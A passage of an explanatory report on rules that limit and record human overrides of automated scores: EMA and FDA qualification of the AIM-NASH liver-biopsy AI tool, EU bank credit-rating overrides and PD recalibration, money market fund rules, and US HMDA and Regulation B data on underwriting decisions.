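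The AI workflow had a lower kappa than these panels for steatosis (0.676 against 0.743), fibrosis (0.655 against 0.719) and inflammation (0.422 against 0.443), and a higher one for ballooning (0.563 against 0.522). All four results were within the 0.1 margin. But the panels did measurably better on steatosis and fibrosis, where the whole confidence interval for the difference was below zero. A company that replaces a panel with the tool gives up some accuracy on those two features in exchange for more repeatable scores and less work for pathologists.

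The AI workflow is particularly weak on early fibrosis. PathAI's *Follow-up Qualification List of Issues Response* of January 2024, its second set of answers to EMA, breaks the results down by stage. Unaided pathologists agreed with the consensus on 60.0% of the slides it put at stage 1, while pathologists using the AI agreed on 34.7%. The AI workflow put 77 of those 170 slides at stage 2 or 3, which would have met the fibrosis requirement of many trials. It was one stage too high on 62 of the 77. If the AI gives stage 2 and the trial's pathologist correctly sees stage 1, the band prevents the pathologist from correcting it.

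The panel's consensus and the AI workflow placed nearly the same number of slides at stage 2 or 3 (943 and 944), but only 804 slides were in both groups. A trial that enrolled patients by the AI workflow's fibrosis stage would recruit about as many as one that used the panel's, but about 15% of them would be different. PathAI compared response rates in two of the trials to see whether this mattered, and EMA found no relevant difference in the results.

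Published studies have reported kappas of 0.75 and 0.84 for fibrosis, higher than the tool's 0.65. PathAI first told EMA that these studies had used the same linear weights as its own, which would make the figures directly comparable. In its January 2024 answers, PathAI corrected this and said the older studies had used a method that tends to give higher values. The correction makes the tool's result look less weak. EMA's opinion, adopted thirteen months later, still contains the original statement.

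### How little the pathologists could change

In the main study, pathologists disagreed with the AI by one point in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the feature. They disagreed by two points in 0.27% to 1.83% of cases, according to EMA, though PathAI gives the low end as 0.37%. So for every feature, roughly 90% or more of the disagreements had no effect on the reported value.

This explains why the AI scored almost the same with a pathologist as without one. The kappas for steatosis, inflammation and ballooning differ by 0.003 or less, as expected if the workflow discards nearly all of the pathologist's judgment. These small differences do not show that the pathologists had nothing to add. The largest difference, 0.017, was for fibrosis, which had the most rejections, so the overrides may have helped slightly. Part of that gain could also come from slides that the pathologists set aside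 as unreadable.

The published comparisons lack a third arm in which pathologists see the AI's scores and can change any of them. This arm would show whether one-point changes move scores towards the consensus, in which case the band discards useful information, or away from it, in which case the band protects the trial. The experiments in other fields that Berger and colleagues analysed suggest that people who make the final decision often reject correct advice. That favours some kind of band, but the experiments provide little evidence on whether it should be one point wide or two.

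The band also inflates agreement between pathologists who use the tool. On 79 slides that several pathologists scored with the AI, their kappas with one another ranged from 0.906 to 1, and for inflammation every pair had a kappa of exactly 1. Without the AI, kappas for inflammation ranged from −0.047 to 0.466. Two pathologists who must both accept the AI's score of 1 will appear to agree even if one privately favours 0 and the other 2. The trial does get the same score from either of them, which is valuable for comparing patients over time, but this isn't evidence that the pathologists have come to see the slides in the same way.

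### Rejected slides and the result of a trial

Although rejections are rare, EMA was concerned that they would leave a trial with scores from two sources. The AI would score most slides, and two people would score the rejected ones. If a drug changed how liver tissue looked and caused the tool to make more errors, pathologists would reject more slides from treated patients than from the placebo group. Part of the apparent drug effect could then come from the change of scorer.

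EMA advises companies to plan a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the main calculation under a different assumption to see whether the conclusion holds. The company would calculate the drug's effect once with the AI's scores for every slide and once with human scores for the rejected slides. If the two results were similar, mixing AI and human scores would not matter.

EMA's proposed analysis will usually be reassuring at the rates in the validation study. In a trial with 300 patients per group, a rejection rate of 1.83% means five or six rejected fibrosis scores per group at each of two biopsies. Even if each involved a different patient, changing them all would affect about 11 patients per group, or less than 4%. One-point disagreements, at 15% to 22%, would affect 45 to 66 patients per group at each biopsy for a single feature. The analysis does not cover these disagreements, although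 they are far more likely to change a result.

The choice of scorer can determine whether a trial succeeds. PathAI and several drug companies rescored completed trials using the AI without a pathologist's review. In a phase 2 trial of pegbelfermin, the effect on the main measure was statistically significant with the AI's scores but not with the central pathologist's. In a phase 2 trial of resmetirom, the effect was significant with every scorer, but its size varied. The share of treated patients whose activity score improved by at least two points was 41% with the AI's scores, 56% with the central pathologist's and 42% with another pathologist's. EMA noted that the tool's scores strengthened some results and weakened others, and saw no sign of systematic bias.

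### Did the FDA qualify the same rule?

According to the FDA's public statement (FDA, 2025), pathologists review the slide and the tool's outputs "before accepting or rejecting the AI-generated scores" and are fully responsible for the final interpretation. The statement does not mention a band. On the plainest reading, a pathologist who would score ballooning as 2 could reject the AI's score of 1.

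But EMA's formal statement of the tool's purpose, like the FDA's announcement, mentions only accepting or rejecting each score. The two-point rule appears later in EMA's opinion, in the description of the workflow. The FDA's announcement is much shorter, so the rule's absence from it does not show that the agency approved a different one. It is unclear whether a pathologist in an American trial may change a score by one point. A company that plans one trial for both regulators should settle this with the FDA and write the answer into the protocol, because patient A's admission depends on it.

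If the band does apply in the United States, "fully responsible" overstates the pathologist's authority over the score. A pathologist who sees grade 2 ballooning would have to sign for grade 1 and answer for it afterwards, much like the people in Elish's "moral crumple zones", who are blamed for outcomes they had little control over.

The agencies also describe the evidence differently. EMA accepted that the tool was superior for inflammation and ballooning, whereas FDA says only that the tool agreed with expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists did.

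### The rules on trial records

American and international rules both require trials to keep the history of a score. In the United States, 21 CFR Part 11 covers electronic records that FDA regulations require or that companies submit to the agency. Section 11.10(e) applies to whatever operators enter, modify or delete, and it forbids changes that obscure earlier entries. Companies must let the FDA inspect and copy the audit trail, and they must keep it for at least as long as the record itself. For a drug trial, that means years, while the AI Act's minimum for logs is six months.

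The current international standard for good clinical practice, ICH E6(R3), has applied in the EU since July 2025. Unlike the American rule, it also covers automated actions and, where applicable, the reasons for changes. Under the standard, systems should keep a history of workflow steps, such as sending a slide for review, as well as changes in the data.

Suppose the AI scores a biopsy as fibrosis stage 1 and the pathologist changes the score to stage 3. Under the American rule, the original score must remain readable once the system has saved it, and the audit trail must show when the pathologist entered the new one. Under E6(R3), the AI's original score is an entry in the audit trail, and an inspector can expect to find the reason for the change and the steps that led to it.

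Neither text helps with patient A. The pathologist thought the ballooning score should be 2 but accepted the AI's 1, so no value changed. An audit trail that meets both standards could show only that the AI gave a 1 and the pathologist agreed. An auditor could not tell this case from one in which the pathologist really saw a 1.

### A log for one rejected score

The invented log below follows one fibrosis score from the AI's output to the reported value when the two pathologists fail to agree.

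| Time (UTC) | Source | Entry | Reason or rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2026, 09:14 | AIM-NASH, version 1.5 | Stage 1 | Automatic score |
| 4 March, 13:02 | Primary pathologist | Rejects stage 1, proposes stage 3 | Scar tissue bridges several areas that the overlay left unmarked |
| 4 March, 13:03 | System | Sends slide to second pathologist, hides the proposed stage 3 | Difference of two points |
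| 6 March, 10:40 | Second pathologist | Accepts stage 1 | Considers the bridges an effect of how the tissue was cut |
| 9 March, 15:00 | Both pathologists | No agreement on call | Each keeps their own score |
| 9 March, 15:20 | Primary pathologist | Stage 3, final | Primary pathologist's score stands if there is no consensus |

The log should also record the trial, the patient's code, the slide and the exact scan. The tool always gives the same result for the same image, but it can give different results for different scans of the same slide. When three sites scanned the same slides, the AI's fibrosis stages agreed only 87% of the time. An auditor who ran the tool on a new scan might get stage 2 instead of the logged stage and wrongly conclude that someone had altered the record.

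The version number matters because EMA qualified only the current, locked version of the tool. A company that uses the tool must describe even minor software changes when it applies to sell its drug. Without the version on each score, nobody could tell which scores a change had affected.

The entry at 13:03 records what the second pathologist could see. Their opinion is stronger evidence if they formed it without knowing the first pathologist's score, and an auditor can confirm that only if the system logged what was visible to them. The pathologists' reasons for rejecting scores are also worth keeping. If several report that the overlay missed bridging scars, PathAI can investigate that specific fault, which it couldn't identify from a list of rejected scores alone.

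An auditor can use this log to reconstruct the reported stage 3 and see that the AI and one of the two pathologists favoured stage 1. The log also keeps the AI's rejected score, so the company can put it back to run EMA's sensitivity analysis.

The log for patient A needs one more field for the score that the pathologist would have given, so that the entry would read "AI 1, accepted, own score 2". A company could then recalculate its trial result as if every one-point disagreement had counted. Filling in the field would take little time, because the pathologist already has to compare their own view with the AI's to apply the band. PathAI evidently collected similar scores in its validation study, since it could report how often pathologists differed by one point, and its monitoring plan includes tracking one-point and two-point disagreements.

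Those scores would still come from people who had seen the AI's answer and may have leaned towards it. To measure how pathologists score independently, a trial could have them grade a random sample of slides before they see the tool's results. A sample would be enough to estimate how often each pathologist differs from a consensus panel, and in which direction. Doing this for every slide would lose much of the time and resources the FDA hopes to save.

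## Credit ratings used to set bank capital in Europe

Under European banking rules, an analyst who disagrees with a bank's model can change a borrower's grade but cannot choose the probability of default that comes with it. The bank must calculate that probability from past defaults, counting each borrower under the grade the analyst assigned.

The grades help determine how much capital a bank needs. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners and absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. A bank may calculate the requirement with its own models if its supervisor approves them. The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area. The ECB (2025) reported that in June 2024 these banks used internal models for about 60% of their credit risk, measured by the risk-weighted amounts that determine capital requirements.

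### From a borrower to a capital requirement

A rating model turns facts about a borrower, such as a company's debts and profits, into a score. The bank groups borrowers with similar scores into grades and uses the same probability of default (PD) for every borrower in a grade when it calculates its capital.

To find a grade's PD, the bank counts the borrowers who were in the grade at the start of a year and had not defaulted, then calculates the share who defaulted within that year. It averages these rates over at least five years that include a representative mix of good and bad ones. If 10 out of 1,000 borrowers default in an average year, the PD is 1%.

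The bank puts the PD into a formula in EU law, together with the share of the loan it would lose after a default. The result is a risk weight, which determines the minimum capital:

capital = amount lent × risk weight × 8%

Most banks must hold more than this minimum. For example, a bank might make a €1 million unsecured loan to a company, with an assumed loss of 40% after default, a maturity of two and a half years and no discount for small firms. A PD of 1% gives a risk weight of about 82% and a capital requirement of about €65,600. A PD of 3% raises these to about 114% and €91,300. An analyst who moves the company from the 3% grade to the 1% grade lowers the bank's capital requirement by about €25,700. This gives regulators a reason to be stricter about upgrades than downgrades.

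### What counts as an override

Rating analysts express disagreement by moving a borrower up or down one or more grades, known as notches. They cannot write "default", as the reviewer did in the loan file. Under the 2017 EBA guidelines, the probability of default (PD) becomes 100% only when the bank learns of an actual default, not when an analyst predicts one.

In its guide to internal models, the ECB (2026) defines an override as a discretionary judgment that adjusts or replaces an input, an intermediate result or the final grade. If the final grade differs from the one the model's rules would produce, the difference is an override. An automatic downgrade for borrowers more than 30 days late with a payment does not count, because nobody exercises discretion.

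An analyst's answer to a question that is part of the model, such as a score from 1 to 5 for the quality of a company's management, does not count as an override. The model gives the answer a fixed weight, much like a soft input, except that the weight does not depend on how reliable the analyst is. An override of the final grade is closer to a hard constraint, because the analyst's grade replaces the model's within limits that the bank sets.

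A single rating can involve both treatments. Suppose a model puts a company in grade B, partly because an analyst gave its management 3 out of 5. The analyst then learns that the company's main competitor has closed, which none of the model's questions cover, and moves the company to grade A.

The ECB wants banks to reserve overrides for relevant information that the model does not capture well, such as support from a strong parent company. If a bank upgrades a borrower only because of this support, the borrower's PD should not be lower than the parent's. A bank that makes many upgrades because of parental support should consider adding it to the model. The ECB also expects banks to rely more on a statistical model when they have more data on past borrowers. It considers overrides less likely for retail loans, where information is highly standardised, so they would be unusual for the private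 applicant in the loan file.

### Records and limits

Article 172(3) of the Capital Requirements Regulation, *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2013), requires banks to have a policy on when staff may override a rating, and to document every override and the people responsible. Banks must also analyse how borrowers with overridden ratings performed afterwards, and break the results down by the person responsible.

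Under the EBA guidelines, the record of each override includes its size, the reason, the date and the names of the people who made and approved it. Where possible, analysts pick the reason from a fixed list, which makes the reasons easy to count. If many analysts choose "loss of a major customer", the bank may decide that its model should measure how heavily companies depend on single customers.

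The ECB also expects banks to keep interim ratings, so that the model's grade remains on file after an analyst replaces it. An auditor can then see that an analyst changed the model's B to an A, and why. This audit trail is much fuller than the AI Act explicitly requires.

Banks should let analysts downgrade ratings as far as they see fit, but should restrict upgrades. They also set a maximum override rate for each model and have to act if analysts exceed it. Both authorities regard a high rate as a possible sign of a weak model, as the OCC used to.

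A cap on upgrades can hurt a borrower who deserves a larger upgrade, because the EBA generally wants banks to use the same estimates for lending decisions as for capital. Banks may use different estimates in some cases, for example to leave out safety margins in internal work, but the differences must not change which grade ranks as riskier. A bank therefore cannot lend on the analyst's grade and report the model's grade to its supervisor, or the reverse.

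### Calibration after overrides

Paragraph 89 of the EBA guidelines tells banks to take overrides into account before they calibrate PDs to long-run default rates.

Suppose a model puts 1,000 borrowers in grade A, of whom 10 default within a year, and 1,000 in grade B, of whom 30 default. Before the year began, analysts had moved 100 borrowers from B to A, and 2 of those 100 were among the 30 who defaulted. Assume this year is typical of the long run.

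| Grades used | Grade A | Grade B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's | 10 of 1,000, or 1.00% | 30 of 1,000, or 3.00% |
| After overrides | 12 of 1,100, or 1.09% | 28 of 900, or 3.11% |

Both default rates go up, although the same 40 borrowers default either way. The upgraded borrowers defaulted at a rate of 2%, which made them riskier than the others in A and safer than those who stayed in B. Moving them therefore adds riskier borrowers to A and removes safer ones from B.

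If the bank moved the 100 borrowers but kept the old PDs, it would expect 11 defaults in A and 27 in B, for a total of 38, which is 2 fewer than occurred. With the recalibrated PDs, it would expect 12 and 28, which matches the 40 that occurred. In answer 2019_5029 to a bank's question, the EBA explained that recalibration is meant to avoid the bias that arises when calibration ignores overrides, such as those based on information the model lacks.

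The effect on capital is easier to see if each borrower owes €1 million on the terms above. These totals come from unrounded risk weights:

| Grades and PDs used | Minimum capital |
|---|---|
| Model's grades, original PDs | €157.0 million |
| Analysts' grades, original PDs | €154.4 million |
| Analysts' grades, recalibrated PDs | €157.5 million |

The 100 upgrades would lower the bank's capital requirement by €2.6 million without recalibration, but with it the total is slightly higher than under the model's grades. The requirement for each upgraded borrower still falls, from €91,300 to €67,700, but it rises by about €2,000 for each of the other borrowers in A and by about €900 for each borrower left in B. Analysts therefore have much less scope to lower the bank's total requirement through generous upgrades.

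Recalibration does not make the PD accurate for the upgraded borrowers. They now have a PD of 1.09%, although 2% of them defaulted. A soft input could give them a probability between those of A and B. The bank could also create a separate grade for them, but the ECB discourages grades with very few borrowers, and 2 defaults are too few to estimate a PD well.

The correction also comes late. An upgraded borrower immediately receives the new grade's PD, which reflects earlier years' overrides. If analysts upgrade more generously this year, the PD for grade A will be too low until the bank observes the resulting defaults and revises it. Paragraph 89 requires banks to analyse the effects of a change in their override policy, but a gradual change in analysts' habits may be harder to notice.

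Banks treat precautionary downgrades differently. A bank that lacks recent accounts for a company may have to assume a higher risk when it calculates capital. Under paragraph 74 of the guidelines, it leaves out this adjustment when it assigns borrowers to grades for the default statistics. Otherwise, sound companies with missing paperwork would be placed in the worse grades and make those grades look safer than they are.

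### Did the analysts improve the ratings?

One common measure for the before-and-after comparison that the EBA requires is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a worse grade than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, with ties counting as half. A model that ranked borrowers at random would score 50%.

In the example, the grades score 62.8% both before and after overrides. The upgrades made no difference because 2 of the 100 upgraded borrowers defaulted, which is exactly the average rate for the whole portfolio (40 out of 2,000). One default more or fewer among them would have changed whether the analysts appeared to help, since the score would have been 64.0% with 1 default and 61.5% with 3.

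These numbers are too small to show who was right. If the upgraded borrowers belonged in A, with a 1% risk of default each, 2 or more out of 100 would default about 26% of the time, assuming that defaults are independent. If they were no better than the rest of B, with a 3% risk each, 2 or fewer would default about 42% of the time.

The analysis by person that Article 172(3) requires is based on even less data. If five analysts had each made 20 of the upgrades, at least three of them would have had no defaults. A bank would need many years of records to estimate each analyst's reliability well enough for a soft input. The law does require banks to collect those records, and experiments with loan officers are another way to find out whether human adjustments help.

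### When the bank replaces its model

A bank can run a new model on old data, but it cannot know which results its analysts would have overridden. The bank that submitted question 2019_5029 argued that it therefore could not apply paragraph 89 to a new model before putting the model into use.

It said analysts would have to re-examine every borrower at every past date, in the economic conditions of the time, using a model they hardly knew. Reusing the old overrides would not work either, because analysts had made them in response to the old model's inputs and weights. Some would also be redundant. For example, if analysts used to downgrade companies that depended on one customer, and the new model measures that dependence, copying the old downgrades would count that weakness twice.

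The bank proposed to leave overrides out of the first calibration and correct the PDs in later annual reviews, once analysts had used the new model. It said one sign that a correction was needed was a default rate below the PD before the override but above the PD after it. The 100 upgraded borrowers fit this description, since their 2% default rate is between B's original PD of 3% and A's original PD of 1%.

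The EBA did not accept the delay. It answered that banks should generally calibrate on grades that include overrides of both inputs and outputs. An input override carries over if the new model still uses that input. For example, if an analyst corrected a company's 2022 revenue and the new model also uses revenue, the bank calibrates with the corrected figure.

For output overrides, the bank should rely on the grades it assigned at the time. If these are missing or no longer suitable, for example because the new model has different grades, the bank should adjust the probabilities of default as far as it can and add an extra amount, called a margin of conservatism, to cover the remaining uncertainty. It reassesses the margin at the next annual review.

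The answer gives no formula for the adjustment or the margin. The ECB guide suggests that analysts re-rate a representative sample of recent cases under the new override policy. Suppose the new model, before overrides, again puts 1,000 borrowers in each grade, with PDs of 1% and 3%. Analysts re-rate 200 borrowers in B and upgrade 20, so the bank expects about 100 upgrades in all.

The sample is too recent to show how many of the upgraded borrowers will default. The bank could assume 2%, the rate among its earlier upgrades, and raise the PD for A from 1.00% to 1.09%. If its analysts cannot tell the safer borrowers in B from the rest, 3 of the 100 upgraded borrowers would default, and grade A would have 13 defaults among 1,100 borrowers, or 1.18%. The bank could cover that possibility with a margin of 0.09 percentage points, the difference between the two PDs.

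The bank was right that it could not replay old overrides, and the EBA's answer allows for this. But the bank's solution would have let it use a new model for a year or more with PDs that did not account for its analysts' upgrades, and in the example those PDs predict too few defaults. The objection to adding a margin is stronger if analysts mostly downgrade, as the limits on upgrades encourage them to do. If they had instead moved 100 borrowers with a 2% default rate from A to B, the original PDs would have predicted 42 defaults when 40 occurred. A margin would then raise required capital even though the estimates were already cautious.

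### The rules in 2026

In August 2026, the EBA still listed the 2017 guidelines as in force. That February, its *Simplification and assessment of the credit risk framework* (2026) had put forward preliminary ideas for revising them and invited comments until 10 May. The ideas include merging the guidelines on internal models and offering a simpler way to set margins of conservatism where the components are complex or might count the same risk twice. The simpler method could make the adjustment for missing overrides easier to calculate.

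The discussion paper also mentions conservative overrides for environmental risks. Under the ECB's guide, banks should already consider such overrides where they lack data on a material risk. For example, a bank whose model has no information on flooding could downgrade a company with a factory on a flood plain.

The current version of the ECB's guide, dated 26 June 2026, drops material on how much of an unused credit line borrowers draw before they default, but keeps the expectations on overrides. The duties in Article 172(3) are binding, but the ECB (2026) stressed on the same day that its supervisory guides are not, and that they create no new legal obligations.

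In its paper, the EBA asks which override rules should apply to PD models that give each borrower an individual PD instead of the PD of a grade. Fewer than 10% of PD models do this. Analysts cannot move a borrower by a notch in these models. Each borrower is technically a separate grade with a default rate of either 0% or 100%, so a recalculation like the one from 3.00% to 3.11% is impossible without first grouping the borrowers. The EBA is considering a method that would sort the individual PDs into groups for certain tests.

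A soft input also produces individual probabilities, such as the 31% in the loan file, so a bank that used soft inputs would face the same problem. It could sort the combined probabilities into grades and calibrate each grade on its defaults. The ECB's definition suggests that the analyst's label would be an ordinary model input, not an override, if the formula for combining it with the model's probability were a fixed part of the rating system.

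### A stricter rule for money market funds

Money market funds lend for short periods to governments, banks and companies. EU rules require their managers to use an internal method to assess the credit quality of what they buy, and restrict overrides far more than the banking rules do. Better Regulation's *Article 7 Overrides* reprints the version of this provision that UK law retained after Brexit. Managers may override the method's result only in exceptional circumstances, such as stressed markets, and only for an objective reason. They must document the decision, the reason and the person responsible.

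A bank analyst who learns in a calm month that a borrower has lost its biggest customer can downgrade the borrower straight away. A fund manager with the same information would also have to show that the circumstances were exceptional. The article applies equally to upgrades and downgrades, so it restricts a cautious manager as much as a generous one.

It also does not require managers to compare their overrides with later defaults, as Article 172(3) requires of banks. Managers would learn little from this comparison, because the issuers that these funds lend to rarely default. A fund with no defaults lacks the data that a bank with 40 defaults among 2,000 borrowers can use to recalibrate its grades when its analysts are too generous.

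## Mortgage and consumer lending data in the United States

American mortgage lenders must report an automated system's recommendation and their own decision to the government in separate fields, so an override does not erase the recommendation it replaced. European banks also record the model's grade beside the analyst's, but in their own files.

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 (HMDA) requires most mortgage lenders to file a register with one row for each application or loan. Regulators use these registers to look for discrimination, among other things. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the Act through Regulation C. According to the CFPB's *2026 FIG (Filing Instructions Guide)*, each row has 110 fields. Field 11 holds the action the lender took, and fields 68 to 72 hold its reasons for a denial. Fields 96 to 101 identify the automated underwriting system,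 and fields 102 to 107 hold that system's result.

An automated underwriting system takes the details of a mortgage application and returns a recommendation. The best known are Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter and Freddie Mac's Loan Product Advisor. Both companies buy mortgages from lenders and package them into securities. Regulation C covers a system only if it assesses both the applicant's credit risk and whether its developer could buy, insure or guarantee the loan. Many results therefore have two parts. For example, Desktop Underwriter returns "Approve/Ineligible" when the credit risk is acceptable but the loan does not meet Fannie Mae's conditions, perhaps because it is too large.

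A lender must report the result from an automated underwriting system even if its underwriters ignored it. The CFPB's *§ 1003.4 Compilation of reportable data*, which includes the official commentary on the rule, gives the example of a lender that runs an application through the system before its own underwriting begins and must still record the result in its register.

### An approval followed by a denial

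Suppose someone applies in March 2026 for a conventional mortgage, one without government insurance or a government guarantee. Desktop Underwriter returns "Approve/Eligible", using the salary on the application. The underwriter, the employee who decides on the loan, cannot get the employer to confirm that salary and denies the application. The lender's row includes these entries:

| Field | Entry | Meaning |
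|---|---|---|
| 5, loan type | 1 | Conventional |
| 11, action taken | 3 | Application denied |
| 12, action date | 20260320 | 20 March 2026 |
| 68, first reason for denial | 6 | Unverifiable information |
| 96, system | 1 | Desktop Underwriter |
| 102, result | 1 | Approve/Eligible |

The denial and the "Approve/Eligible" result together show that the lender turned down an applicant whom the system had found acceptable. An examiner who saw only one of them might assume that the lender and the system agreed. The reason code suggests why they differed. "Unverifiable information" suggests a disagreement about an input, because the underwriter did not trust the salary that the system had used. A code of 1, for the debt-to-income ratio, could mean that the lender had a stricter limit than Fannie Mae or that the underwriter judged the same ratio more harshly.

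The pair is less informative to an examiner when the system returns a cautious result and the lender approves the loan. None of the result codes means "deny". A doubtful application typically gets "Refer" or "Refer with Caution", and a person then has to underwrite it manually. Approving such a loan is hardly an override, because the system left the decision to the underwriter.

Pairs become more useful when an examiner counts them across many rows. In this invented example, a lender denies the same share of men and women:

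| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| System result "Approve/Eligible" | 800 | 900 |
| Denied despite that result | 40 (5%) | 108 (12%) |
| System result "Refer with Caution" | 200 | 100 |
| Denied after that result | 160 (80%) | 92 (92%) |
| All denials | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |

Underwriters rejected women the system had approved more than twice as often as men it had approved, a gap far too large to be due to chance. The denial rates alone look even-handed and hide this gap because the system's results favour women. The gap could still have an innocent explanation, such as more women in this sample having income that was hard to verify. The reason codes would give a first indication, but settling the question would require checking the loan files.

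The register has no field for later repayment, so it cannot show whether the underwriters were right. It identifies the loan originator, who handles the application, but not the underwriter, and it does not distinguish a denial by a person from one by the lender's own software. Because the system's result is a category and not a probability, nobody could use the register to recalculate a soft input like the 31% in the loan file.

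### Choosing among several results

Lenders often run an application through more than one system, or through the same one twice. The commentary on section 1003.4(a)(35) sets an order for choosing which result to report:

1. The lender reports the result from the system that matches the loan type. If it tries the Federal Housing Administration's (FHA) TOTAL Scorecard and then a system for other loans, but makes an FHA-insured loan, it reports the TOTAL result.
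2. If that does not settle the matter, it reports the result from the system that matches the loan's purchaser, insurer or guarantor. A lender that used the systems of two securitisers, companies that turn loans into securities, and sold the loan to one of them in the same year reports that company's result.
3. If several results remain, it reports the one closest in time to the credit decision.

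If the lender obtained the results at the same time and none of these steps separates them, it reports all of them, up to five.

These steps give each loan a sensible entry, but they can hide an override. Suppose the underwriter in the example learns that the applicant's salary is lower than stated, corrects it and runs Desktop Underwriter again. The second result is "Refer with Caution", and the underwriter denies the loan. The lender reports only the second result, so the register does not show the earlier approval. This entry is arguably the better one for judging the decision, because the second result is based on the correct salary. But an examiner who wanted to know how often underwriters change inputs, and for which applicants, would have to look in the lender's own files.

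The order in which a lender runs the systems can change the result it reports, even if the inputs stay the same. Suppose Desktop Underwriter returns "Approve/Eligible" for a conventional loan, Loan Product Advisor later returns "Caution", and the underwriter denies the application. Both systems suit the loan type, and a denied conventional application has no purchaser, so the lender reports the later result, "Caution". If the lender had run the systems in the opposite order, it would report "Approve/Eligible", and the register would show a denial after a system approval.

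### Gaps in the data

A lender enters "not applicable" if it underwrote the application entirely by hand or bought the loan from another lender, or if the applicants are companies or others that are not natural persons. It also does so if the system's developer has never securitised, insured or guaranteed mortgages. A lender that does not know or reasonably believe that the developer has ever done any of these may enter "not applicable", provided it has reasonable procedures for finding out, such as asking the developer every year.

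The rule about developers leaves out many models that banks build for themselves. A bank that has never securitised a mortgage does not have to report its own system, even if that system recommends a decision on every application. If the bank overrode the model in thousands of cases, each row would still read "not applicable". A bank that has securitised even one mortgage must report its own system if the system meets the rest of the definition.

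Small lenders report less data or none. The CFPB exempted depository institutions with assets of $59 million or less at the end of 2025 from collecting HMDA data in 2026. Some other banks and credit unions with low lending volumes are partially exempt and may enter "exempt" for the system's result and the reasons for denial. When they do, examiners can see what the lender did but have nothing in the register to compare it with.

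People outside the government cannot see both the underwriting system's result and the lender's decision for any lender. Banking Exchange's *CFPB gives some mortgage lenders reporting choice* described a proposal to leave the system's result out of the public data, along with credit scores and exact dates, and the CFPB later adopted that exclusion. A researcher can learn that a lender used Desktop Underwriter and denied an applicant, but not whether the system had approved the loan.

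Some in the industry want to return to something like the shorter register that lenders filed before 2018, which had no fields for these systems. One complaint is that results can change after a lender has acted on an application. This is a fair point about loans that lenders sell, because the buyer can determine which result the lender reports. It is weaker for denials, because no later sale can change the result. The National Community Reinvestment Coalition (NCRC), which supports keeping the data, argues that the extra work is small because lenders already collect most of the information to underwrite and sell their loans.

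The CFPB's rule of 1 May 2026 drops reasons for denial from the small-business lending data that lenders must start collecting in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements* (2026). Without those reasons, an examiner could not tell from the data whether a lender had doubted a figure in the application or considered the loan too risky.

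### What a rejected applicant must learn

Regulation B applies to mortgages and other consumer loans. It implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which prohibits discrimination in lending. A lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses the application, it must give the principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them.

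The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* explains that the reasons a lender gives for denying an application depend on which part of the process the applicant failed. If the lender denies the application because of a credit score, the reasons must relate to factors in the scoring system. If the application passes the scoring stage but an underwriter denies it, the reasons must relate to what the underwriter reviewed, even if the score used the same factors. If the score falls in a "gray band" where the lender neither approves nor denies based on the score, and an underwriter then reviews the application and denies it, the reasons must come from both the score and the underwriter's review.

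The applicant with the unconfirmed salary passed the automated stage, so the lender's letter should mention the unverified income rather than the weakest points in Desktop Underwriter's assessment, which did not cause the denial. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The CFPB also considers listing more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant.

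Finding the reasons behind a score takes some arithmetic. One method that the CFPB accepts compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed. Suppose the pass mark is 200:

| Factor | Applicant | Average among those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 55 | 60 | 5 |
| Time in job | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Savings | 35 | 40 | 5 |
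| Existing debt | 45 | 50 | 5 |
| Total | 155 | 200 | 45 |

Time in job is clearly the main reason. The CFPB also lets lenders compare the applicant with the average for all applicants. If that average were 70 points for savings and 55 for time in job, the applicant would fall 35 points short on both, and savings would be as important a reason as time in job. Lenders can therefore send different but acceptable letters for the same score.

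When an underwriter decides by judgment, the lender has no points to compare. The reasons given for the decision must relate to factors in the applicant's record that the underwriter actually reviewed, so the lender depends on what the underwriter wrote down at the time.

This creates a difficulty for soft inputs. In the loan file, the weaker reviewer's label raised the chance of default from 10% to 31%. With a cut-off of 20%, the bank would deny the loan only because of the label. The CFPB's examples treat scoring and judgment as separate components, but a soft input merges them into one probability. The bank could argue that the applicant passed the model and failed the review, or that both contributed to the denial, as in the gray band. Either way, the bank needs to know which facts led the reviewer to write "default". It could recalculate the 31% from a database containing the 10%, the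 label and the reviewer's error rates, but it could not write the denial letter from those records alone.

### How examiners test overrides for discrimination

Fair lending examiners distinguish between high-side overrides, where the lender denies an applicant whose score passed, and low-side overrides, where it approves one whose score failed. Either can be legitimate, and the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Overrides and Second Review Process* acknowledges that overrides can widen access to credit. But it warns that a lender may be discriminating if it makes exceptions for some applicants and not for similar ones.

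To test for this, examiners compare a legally protected group with a control group. Suppose they compare women with men at a lender whose pass mark is 620. They start with the men the lender approved despite scores below 620. If the lowest of those scores was 590, and the lender justified that approval by the man's large savings, the examiners look at every woman who scored 590 or more and was refused. If one of them scored 605 and had similar savings, the lender has to explain why she did not get the same exception.

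For high-side overrides, examiners make the reverse comparison. If the lender refused a woman with a score of 690 because she had only recently started her job, they look for men who got the loan with scores of 690 or less and equally recent jobs. They also check the lender's override policy for rules based on location or score ranges, since these could treat groups differently.

To make these comparisons, examiners need the score, the decision and the reason for each exception. If a lender recorded only its final decisions, examiners could not identify the overrides. Reasons such as "compensating factors" help little, because examiners cannot check whether another applicant had the same factors.

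A lender can run the same comparisons itself, but the results may not stay private. Regulation B legally protects the results of a "self-test". The FDIC's *Consumer Compliance Examination Manual* (2025) limits that term to exercises that create information not available from loan records, which would include sending people to pose as applicants. An analysis of existing override records does not qualify.

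Federal agencies have recently narrowed the kinds of discrimination they look for. Disparate treatment means treating similar applicants differently because of a trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means applying a rule to everybody that harms one group more and lacks sufficient justification. The Oklahoma Bankers Association's *Disparate impact deleted from FDIC exam manual* (2025) reported that the FDIC removed disparate impact from its manual in August 2025 and said it would rely only on evidence of disparate treatment.

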